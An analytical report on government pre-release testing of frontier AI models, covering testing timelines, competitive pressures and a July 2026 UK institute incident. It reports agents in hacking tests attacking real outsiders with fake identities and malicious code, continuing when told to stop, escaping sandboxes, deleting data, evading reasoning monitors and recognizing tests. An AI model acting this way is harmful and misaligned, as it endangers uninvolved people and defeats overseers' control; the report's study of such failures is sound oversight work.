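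The reports were about OpenAI's own staff and outside testers in general, so they are only indirect evidence about governments. A few weeks later, the UK institute began the safeguard work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that continued through their launches in July and August. OpenAI gave the institute more than two months, compared with the few days it reportedly gave some testers. The type of test may explain much of the difference. Work on safeguards can start with prototypes, but tests of what a model can do have to wait for a nearly finished version. A crowded launch schedule therefore cuts into tests of dangerous abilities the most.

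### Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, it said the model beat rival systems by "meaningful margins" on industry benchmarks, but it published no safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the company had given the UK institute earlier generations of Gemini but would not say whether it had submitted this one. Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On April 28, it published the details of the safety tests, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

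That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI UK's open *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. The letter accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where Google had promised to test models before deploying them and to disclose what part governments played.

Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that a Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK institute, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The reply was true but omitted that the institute received the model only after the March 25 release, as Google told TIME.

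Google said the report was missing because the March version was "experimental". It planned to collect feedback from users and publish its tests with the production version. But within days it opened the experimental version to all its hundreds of millions of free users, because it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap". Under Google's definition of launch, a government test in April could still count as before launch.

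OpenAI used a similar label that spring, when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". The lack of a report doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped testing, but a company that decides what counts as a launch or a frontier model can leave a model out of testing without formally breaking any promise.

Competition is the most likely reason for Google's hurry, though the company never said so, and poor coordination between its product and safety teams could also have caused the late submission. The consequences were mild. When a member of Parliament asked about the case in July, the minister Feryal Clark answered that the government expected companies to stand by their agreements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). The late submission did not lead to a withdrawal either, since Google was still giving the UK institute early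 access in 2026.

### How long government testers have had

The published figures come from a handful of releases, and they measure different things:

| Model | Release | Government testers' time before release |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | UK institute: none |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | July and August 2025 | UK institute: from May, on safeguards |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute: less than a week |
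| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute: eight days; US center: about a week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute: three working days; US center: about a week |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | UK institute: described only as "limited" |

The drop in testing time from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is weaker evidence of a race than it first appears. If the eight days were calendar days, they included at most six working days, so the institute's time fell by about half. Opus 4.6 was also an update to a model the institute had tested three months earlier, and the US center's time barely changed. Access was already short in 2024, when UK AISI and US AISI described theirs as lasting "a limited period" in their summary of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test. In 2026, both governments had several weeks to attack the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Tests of abilities have usually been far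 shorter than the European minimum, but the record doesn't show that they are steadily getting shorter.

Testers don't always see the final version. The UK institute examined a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and it couldn't check the last changes to GPT-5.5's safeguards. A snapshot may be nearly identical to the released model, or the developer may have retrained it since, and readers can rarely tell from the system card how much changed.

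OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the clearest account of what testers can't learn when they lack time. The UK institute tested whether Astra could hide what it was doing from systems that monitor its written reasoning. When told to follow rules about what that reasoning contained, Astra did so 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning. The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But it couldn't complete the tests in which Astra would work as an agent, so it made no claim about whether the model would actually get past a monitor.

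OpenAI ran such tests itself and found that Astra sometimes could, when instructed to. The public therefore learned about the problem, but only from the company selling the model. If OpenAI had found nothing, the institute would have had no agent tests of its own to check that result against.

Giving testers more information can partly make up for giving them less time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer with a tight deadline could share more of its internal results, or let testers see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, so that they need fewer trials for a reliable estimate. But testers also need time to use what they get, so receiving 500 pages of documents with three days left wouldn't help them much.

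### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies take competition into account. Four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. The new version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report of shortened tests, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to this framework.

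Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had contained a similar exception since October 2024. If a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then be adding little to the total risk. Google DeepMind's framework also said that whether the company adopted some measures might depend on whether other companies did.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy around this idea, which had previously been an exception for unusual circumstances. The company had promised to hold back a model until it had the required safeguards. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the world could end up less safe.

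This argument has some merit, because if a rival has already released a model that will help anyone attack a power grid, keeping a second one off the market protects the grid very little. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and each has an interest in believing that they are careless. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent such self-serving judgments, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

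These clauses concern a developer's own safeguards and don't mention government testing, but they could make that testing less useful. A finding that a safeguard is too weak matters most when the developer has promised to fix the weakness before launch, and a promise that depends on what rivals do may lapse when competition is most intense.

With Astra, by contrast, OpenAI tightened its safeguards and paused internal work that did not meet them, even though Anthropic already had powerful hacking models. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI had also delayed the release because of the model's hacking ability. This is one case, and the government had pressured OpenAI over GPT-5.6 only weeks before. But it shows that a leading developer can accept a delay in a close race when it thinks the danger is serious enough.

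### Rivals that nobody tests before release

A common waiting period works only if it covers every developer that could take customers from those that wait, and the American arrangement has two large gaps. The August 2026 framework leaves out open models, at least for now, according to two attendees cited by 高. Chinese developers give the US center no early access, so it can study their models only after release.

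How much this matters depends on how far behind those rivals are. UK AISI's trends report put the gap between open models and the best closed ones at four to eight months. A three-day delay uses up 1% to 3% of that lead, which is hardly a reason to skip a test. A 30-day delay uses up an eighth to a quarter of it. Competition from untested models is therefore a weak argument against the tests developers have accepted, but a fairly strong one against a compulsory month's wait. If the gap shrank to a few weeks, even short delays would start to hurt developers.

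Competition on price could also discourage testing. A company that sells access to a closed model pays for testing, monitoring and staff to answer officials' questions, while the publisher of an open model may pay for none of these. But these costs are small compared with the cost of building the models, so they probably affect few decisions.

The exemption for open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. If testers find a flaw in a closed model after release, the developer can fix it or take the model offline, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release rather than after therefore matters most for open models. Officials may have exempted these models because they are behind the frontier, or because companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on them.

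### Why shorter tests are likelier than withdrawal

The number of companies with US testing agreements rose from two to five in May 2026, during some of the fiercest competition the industry had seen. If competition made developers abandon testing, that number should have fallen as competition intensified. Each new member also makes testing less of a disadvantage for the others, because fewer rivals can launch without it.

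This is good evidence against a rush to withdraw, but weak evidence that competition won't erode the tests themselves. Developers give up little by joining. The Next Web noted that they can leave at any time, and the public terms set no minimum number of days. The government was also pressing developers hard that spring, so some may have joined even though competition still mattered to them.

A developer in a hurry can shorten testing much more easily than it can withdraw from it. If it sends the model to the testers a few days later, it saves most of the time, keeps its agreement and can still mention the testing in its system card. Officials who might punish a refusal have less reason to object to a short test, especially if they have no standard to compare it with. The most serious publicly known consequence a developer has faced over timing is the letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

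Competition could also lead a developer to withhold one model from government testing, or to exclude one government. Anthropic reportedly did both with Claude Mythos 5.1, though competition may not have been the reason. A developer under pressure would most likely start by withholding a minor update, or by excluding the government whose displeasure would harm it least.

A developer is more likely to withdraw if it can't shorten the test. In the invented example, if officials insisted on a full 30 days with a finished model, the delay alone would cost $600 million, five times what the testing is worth, so the developer would refuse even if it had no rivals. A government that wants more time could ask for earlier versions and run its tests while the company runs its own. That would cost the developer far less, though the testers would see a less finished model.

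## Whether hostile findings, leaks and testing accidents would end cooperation

Before it agrees to a test, a developer can estimate what a week's delay will cost much more easily than it can predict what the testers will find, whether they will keep its secrets, or whether the test itself will hurt somebody.

### Who pays when a test goes badly

A hostile finding hurts the developer most, because the fault is in its own product, but the damage depends on who learns about it. The UK institute can't keep an American model off the market, but it publishes many of its results, so customers, reporters and foreign officials can read them. The US center doesn't publish, but it belongs to the department that issued the June export-control directive, so a bad result there could do great harm without becoming public. ABC News, citing two former officials, said in November 2026 that the center's staff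 now also report informally to a White House office, so a bad result could reach people with the power to act on it even more directly.

Suppose government testers find a flaw that would otherwise cost the developer $200 million. Fixing it costs $20 million, so the finding is worth $180 million. Officials might react by banning the model, which would cost the developer $2 billion, but the developer still expects to gain if it thinks the chance of a ban is below 9%. Refusing the test wouldn't remove that chance, because officials can hear about a flaw from someone else, as they did from Amazon in June.

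If a tester leaks a developer's confidential information, the tester is to blame but the developer bears nearly all of the loss. The government can discipline the person responsible, but it can't take the information back from a rival or a foreign intelligence service.

When a test harms people who never agreed to take part, the developer and the tester share the blame, since one built the model and the other decided how to run it. The Record noted that such accidents in the summer of 2026 had worried policymakers and raised questions about liability and disclosure. One happened at the UK institute and is the best available evidence of how developers react.

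### The UK institute's accident in July 2026

On July 28, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. Staff discovered that an AI agent in a hacking test had been trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose maintainers were not involved in the test. They stopped every run within about an hour and disclosed the accident on August 4 in AISI's *Incident Report*.

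The agents' task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs it found unsanctioned action against real people or organizations, and it counted 19 such actions in all:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
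| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures overstate the number of separate incidents. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which invented several people to pressure a maintainer.

The institute found no evidence of real harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. But the institute admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on people being alert. It warned GitHub, which hosts the project, and contacted others who were affected. It also helped to remove what the agents had left behind.

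Commentators disagreed about who was responsible for the accident. Moon (2026) was headlined *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, which attributed it to the developers' models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) instead wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies while running an evaluation". Developers can't count on the public to blame the government for an accident, even when the government designed the test.

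### What the institute admitted and changed

The institute accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. Testers commonly do this, and customers don't get models in that form. But the institute admitted that it hadn't reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The institute also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction.

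Some of the instructions were also wrong and made the task look impossible unless the agent broke the rules. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 got such instructions in 10 runs and tried to break the rules in seven. The faulty instructions don't fully excuse the model, because in other runs agents targeted outsiders even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

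The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes before it resumed them. Staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. Monitors would watch each test as it ran and could block an action. Staff would also design tests assuming that a capable model might overstep, and check that the intended solution worked. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the institute had also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behavior it might have missed. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, dated October 1, 2026, announced that the changes were in place and that the institute could resume most of its testing after a pause of about two months.

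Safer tests can be less informative. During the pause, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in an environment simulated entirely by another AI model, so nothing Astra did could reach a real person. But in 89% of runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may act more recklessly than it would on a real network, or it may behave better because it suspects someone is checking. Either way, the developer learns less from the test, which weakens one of its main reasons for taking part.

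### The two October assessments

On October 23, Anthropic and the institute published separate analyses of the accident. In July, Anthropic had disclosed three similar incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during tests built by a private partner, and had called them closer to operational failures. On September 9, it added a fourth incident and withdrew that judgment because it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward treating their targets as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real.

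In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic accepted that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs and had affected real people. The assessment called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic rated the case about as serious as the worst one from its private partner's tests. These statements suggest that Anthropic was not trying to shift the blame to the government.

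The institute's report was harsher in its details. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the accident in a simulation. They added more and more evidence to Mythos 5's notes to show that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, though when asked directly it usually answered that attacking would hurt a real person and was out of bounds. When the researchers added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs. Like Anthropic, they concluded that the model had probably reasoned its way to whatever conclusion let it finish the task.

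They also invented 100 scenarios to see how common the problem was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Anthropic's newer models did this much less often: Opus 5 in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none.

Both organizations found that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models they compared and that newer ones behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues did not credit training, because the newer models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Customers have good reason to trust the newer models if training fixed the problem, but if those models merely recognized the test, the drop from 60% to 0.3% is weak evidence of how they behave in actual use.

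The institute suspected that Anthropic's training had rewarded convenient conclusions, but it couldn't settle the matter because it lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trains its models. In its September assessment, Anthropic had looked for a cause of the same bias and found no single one, though it had some evidence that more alignment training reduced the bias. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of its training records.

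The government's figures for the newer models were also milder than Anthropic's. In Anthropic's September replication of one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The two tests used different scenarios, and Anthropic's had no permitted solution, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a government test won't always produce the most damaging result, because a developer that tests its own models seriously may already have published a worse one.

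### How Anthropic and OpenAI treated the institute afterwards

Neither company ended its cooperation. In August, Anthropic publicly thanked the institute and said they were working closely together to gather the details. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group would see versions with sensitive information removed. The institute also arranged to give the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

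For its October report, the institute ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the hacking classifiers off and could read all of their written reasoning, which developers normally show customers only in part or as a summary. The models included Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, both newer than the one that caused the trouble. A developer that had decided to shut the institute out would have been very unlikely to allow this.

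OpenAI's conduct is better evidence about early access. After the August report publicly linked GPT-5.6 Sol to two of the 19 actions, OpenAI still let AISI test its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, before public release. Within two months of the August report, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) publicly reported that Astra carried out such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

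A developer can therefore keep working with a tester after a public hostile finding, but the July accident was a fairly easy case. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already in use outside their companies, so the finding couldn't delay either launch. No outsider suffered serious harm, and no official banned anything as a result. The institute's mistakes also made it easier for everyone to stay on good terms, because neither company had to take all the blame.

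Anthropic also had a practical reason to keep cooperating, because it needed the institute's transcripts for its own investigation. If it had stopped cooperating, the institute could still have published its account, and Anthropic would have had much less to say in reply.

A developer can help investigate an accident without handing over its next unreleased model. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute before releasing it that September, even though the two were investigating the accident together.

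The summer's accidents did interrupt early access for a while. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, the company disclosed that it had paused all outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. The pause applied to every tester, and Anthropic had already lifted it. Anyone who wanted to test an unreleased model with weakened hacking safeguards now had to accept new conditions:

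- The test runs in a sealed environment with no internet access by default. Anthropic has to be involved in any exception for an unreleased model.
- Before the real test, the tester lets the model try to break out under close supervision, and confirms that the task has a solution.
- The instructions state what is off limits.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning and actions as the test runs, alerts a person if the model oversteps, and ends the exercise.

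These conditions closely resemble what the institute had already promised, so it had little reason to object. But it wasn't ready to resume most of its testing until a month after Anthropic reopened access.

Switching to private testers wouldn't have spared Anthropic such accidents. All four incidents in its September assessment happened in tests built by one private partner, and some had worse consequences than the institute's. In one, 15 outside computer systems installed a malicious package that Mythos 5 had published, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 copied a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. A developer that wants this kind of testing has to accept some risk of an accident or do the tests itself. Anthropic's internal environments also had faults, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

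A more serious accident might have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits and led it to refuse to let anyone run its models without safeguards, even if it still wanted to know what they could do. If the maintainer had accepted the code and thousands of companies had installed it, their lawyers would have looked for someone to sue, and a rich developer is a more tempting target than a government research body.

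### Leaks from government testers

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a government tester leaking a developer's model weights, trade secrets or unpublished results. This is only modestly reassuring, because a developer and a government would both have reasons to hide a small leak, and a careful theft might go undetected.

How testers access a model affects what could be stolen from them. Anthropic's new conditions are written for testers who reach the model online while it stays on the developer's servers, so the testers never hold the weights. The conditions also require testers to keep access keys outside the environment where the model is working. Someone who stole a key could use a version of the model without safeguards, but only until Anthropic cancelled the key.

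Classified tests may be riskier in this respect. A secret government network usually can't connect to a company's ordinary servers, so the government might need its own copy of the model. The high-security environments and access logs reported in the August framework would make sense as protection for such copies, and should make theft less likely. But a stolen copy would do far more damage than a stolen key, because the developer couldn't switch it off.

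The information most likely to leak is a list of known weaknesses, a launch date, or a bad result that the developer hasn't fixed. Someone could leak any of these from memory. People who attended the White House briefings in August described the unpublished framework to reporters within days. A tester who had studied OpenAI's defenses could also later go to work for Anthropic. A confidentiality agreement would forbid the tester from using that knowledge, but OpenAI would struggle to prove a breach.

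The July accident suggests that the UK institute's security was decent but too slow. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and the alert came on July 28. The institute didn't report losing any developer's secrets, and the agents never tried to break into its other systems. But a human intruder might have done more damage in the same time.

Developers mostly ask for protection in advance, because they have little recourse afterwards. Besides sealed environments, they want limits on who sees what, such as the two versions of the transcripts that Anthropic and the institute agreed on. They are still willing to share secrets. When METR investigated the four earlier incidents, Anthropic gave it wide access to transcripts and employees, and allowed the employees to discuss confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended. Anthropic chose METR and agreed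 on the terms with it in a contract, which it can't do as easily with a government.

A confirmed leak would probably harm the whole arrangement more than a hostile finding would, because it would worry every developer that had given the same testers its secrets. A hostile finding embarrasses one developer and may even help its rivals. After a leak, developers could protect themselves without withdrawing by continuing to give testers ordinary access to each model but no longer sharing unprotected versions, safeguard designs and lists of weaknesses. Testers would then lose the deeper access that the best findings of 2025 depended on.

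### What the US government stopped publishing

The US center stopped publishing its evaluation reports in 2026. ABC News reported that in August members of Congress began asking why. The government hasn't given a public explanation, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. The loss of experienced staff and the move toward classified testing could each be part of the reason. There is no public evidence that developers asked for the halt.

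The August framework is also unpublished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only the framework's benchmarks and the thresholds for covered models are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the companies the government planned to examine, reviewed a draft, so they knew more about the rules than the public did.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Readers could learn something dangerous from a benchmark on nuclear weapons, and a developer that had seen a test's questions could train a model to pass it. It is much harder to justify keeping everyone outside the process from knowing which officials review a model, how long they have, or what happens if they find something.

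Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, objected that outsiders "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". They also can't see who is helping to shape the framework. The public would have no way to know if the government had set easy tests that every model passed.

### Whether secrecy keeps developers willing

One argument for keeping test findings secret is that testing is voluntary, so a developer that expects its models' worst flaws to become public will show testers less, or nothing. Another is that publishing a flaw before the developer has fixed it helps attackers. On this view, the public benefits more from a private report that leads to a repair than from a published report on a model the testers barely got to see.

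The UK institute's record counts against the stronger form of this argument, that developers need secrecy to cooperate. The institute has repeatedly announced that it could break the leading companies' safeguards, yet it got deeper access in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI also decided to let the institute test Astra weeks after the August disclosure.

The institute may still be keeping its access by being careful about what it publishes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on developers' goodwill. A tester that depends on goodwill has a reason to leave out its most damaging results or word them gently. Outsiders see only the findings the institute chose to publish, which may be the ones it thought developers would tolerate. The October report is at least some evidence against this, because in it the institute described Mythos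 5 as worse than every other model in its comparisons and publicly doubted Anthropic's preferred explanation for the improvement.

ABC News compared testing AI models to testing cars, which the US highway safety agency crashes into walls before sharing the data with the public. Carmakers' tolerance of public results doesn't prove that AI developers would be equally tolerant, because a carmaker can't stop the government from testing a car that is already on sale, while an AI developer can withhold an unreleased model.

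Developers publish bad news about their own models, often in great detail. That suggests they care less about keeping a finding secret than about when it comes out and whether they can respond. In October the institute and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings, then published on the same day and disagreed in public. Anthropic had time to prepare a response but did not control what the institute wrote.

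The disclosures of summer 2026 show that the public loses when such findings stay private, because other developers may not check for similar problems. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. This prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own transcripts, where it found three incidents it hadn't known about. Anthropic might not have looked if OpenAI had told only the government. It discovered a fourth incident, from January, while gathering records for METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It also built simulations based partly on the UK institute's accident to check how its other models would behave.

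Keeping a flaw secret does less harm when the flaw affects only one company's safeguards, because the developer can fix it and other companies may have little to learn from the details. But secrecy still prevents Congress from judging whether the US center is finding anything.

Officials could agree with developers to publish each test report a fixed time after the model's release, such as 60 days, and to leave out details that would help an attacker. The delay would give developers time to fix flaws, so a developer that still refused would be objecting to the publicity itself. If the rule covered every model tested, it would also prevent testers from quietly dropping a result to please a company.

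## Whether political change in the United States would end cooperation

A developer that gives the US center an unreleased model has to trust whoever runs the center, and an election or a single dismissal can change who that is. Since January 2025 the center has been through a change of US president, a bitter dispute between the Pentagon and one of the center's main partners, and a struggle over who controls the center. No developer has publicly withdrawn from American testing because of these events.

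### The change of administration in January 2025

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the center's creation, and Trump revoked that order when he took office. Three days into his term, he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the goal of American dominance in AI. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic looked vulnerable, because NIST had presented them in 2024 as building on Biden's policies.

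The center's staff looked vulnerable too. Most were still on probation, and in early 2025 they were bracing for cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) credited the center's survival to resistance in Congress, the staff's technical skills and general support from the tech industry. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, may also have helped. Fortune (2025) reported that he spoke highly of NIST's work on AI at his confirmation hearing.

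The industry mostly supported the center that winter, and Anthropic had both governments test Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release. A developer that wanted to stop sharing its models could have kept quiet and let DOGE dismiss the testers, so the industry's actions are fairly good evidence that developers wanted the testing to continue. Some companies, however, may simply have preferred a small, friendly office to whatever Congress might have created in its place.

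Axios also reported that Musk's own AI company, xAI, had signed an unannounced memorandum with the center under Biden. The number of companies with American agreements therefore probably rose from three to five in May 2026, not from two. It isn't clear whether xAI had given the center a model to test by March 2025.

The center's aims changed more than its partners did. In March 2025, NIST told scientists who worked with the center to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. In its June statement, the Commerce Department made the center the industry's main point of contact in government. It also told staff to look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and foreign influence in rival countries' AI, and to help secure American dominance of international standards. By September, NIST was describing the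 center's scientists as protecting American AI innovations.

These changes did developers little harm. All four areas covered by the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet still fit the new aims, and the test had not assessed fairness. Most companies presumably also welcomed the center's instruction to resist burdensome regulation abroad.

In May 2026 NIST announced that the center had renegotiated its older agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, but did not say which terms had changed. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed, but the new administration wanted much the same tests as before, for somewhat different reasons. A demand that one of the companies could not accept would have put much more strain on their commitment.

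### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic received such a demand in early 2026, from the Defense Department rather than the center. The department had been using Claude in military operations since 2024, according to an April court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). It now wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

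Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded on February 27 and March 3. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. In the order, Judge Rita Lin called the record the government had submitted to justify these actions "slim".

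Lin struck down the designation on August 27, finding that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, that a company may turn down the military's business but shouldn't keep control over how the military lawfully uses an essential system.

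Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, on federal purchasing, and the federal appeals court in Washington was hearing that case. The government told the appeals court that Lin's ruling did not settle the matter, because the two actions rested on different statutes (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). On September 25 the court sided with the government by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018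 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Yet on May 5, nine weeks after Hegseth's March designation, a Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios that the center's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing".

Anthropic could fight one department and work with another partly because the two departments wanted different things. The Pentagon wanted to decide for itself what to do with Claude, while the center wanted to know what criminals or hostile states could do with it. Anthropic can let government scientists check whether Claude would help someone make a toxin without letting the military put Claude in charge of a weapon. Testing a model is also different from using it for an agency's work, so Trump's order left the center some room to test Claude, though a hostile official could have read the order more broadly.

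Different officials were also involved. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took this seriously and helped reopen communication with the company. Officials who fear a model's hacking abilities have more reason to want it tested, even if the Pentagon distrusts the company that made it.

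Anthropic also had selfish reasons to keep cooperating. It was trying to convince two courts that it was not a threat to national security, and if it had stopped showing its models to government scientists, the Pentagon's lawyers would have cited that against it. It had reason to avoid a second dispute with the government, especially with the Commerce Department, which controls exports.

Keeping the two relationships apart only partly worked. The department behind the testing agreement also issued the export-control directive in June, five weeks after the spokesperson had confirmed the agreement. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed much of that episode to bad personal relations. One source thought Anthropic and the administration seemed to "speak in different languages".

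The appeals ruling may make developers less likely to withdraw from testing. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes Anthropic's argument that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The case is about military purchasing and doesn't directly affect the center's tests, but a developer that has seen a rival lose its government business over one refusal will be more cautious about refusing other government requests.

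### The struggle over who runs the center

The dispute also seems to have affected who led the center. Collin Burns lost the director's job within days in April 2026, and there are two accounts of why. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding, and that an official thanked Burns for being willing to serve. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cited a Washington Post report that Burns had to leave because the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

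The Post's account is more plausible, since departments don't normally replace a director in his first week just to get a slightly better candidate. If it is right, the government replaced a qualified scientist over a quarrel unrelated to testing. Anthropic had reason to be alarmed, but its rivals may have been relieved that they wouldn't be sending their secrets to an office run by someone who had recently worked for a competitor.

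Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios at the time that his appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to announce a successor within weeks. It still hadn't named a permanent director by early November.

The Commerce Department also deleted its announcement of the May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that the link first led to an error message and later to the center's general website. Nobody explained why. The deletion didn't end the agreements, and it may have reflected only a dispute over wording or timing. But a company that had just publicly promised to hand over its models could reasonably wonder whether the government still wanted them.

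Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models. By autumn, the White House was winning. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on October 12 that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier, so the White House had had a say in running it since around the time Burns lost his job.

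A White House official justified the move by citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials described informal reporting that fits the same plan, though Reuters could not immediately get comment on it from the White House or the Commerce Department.

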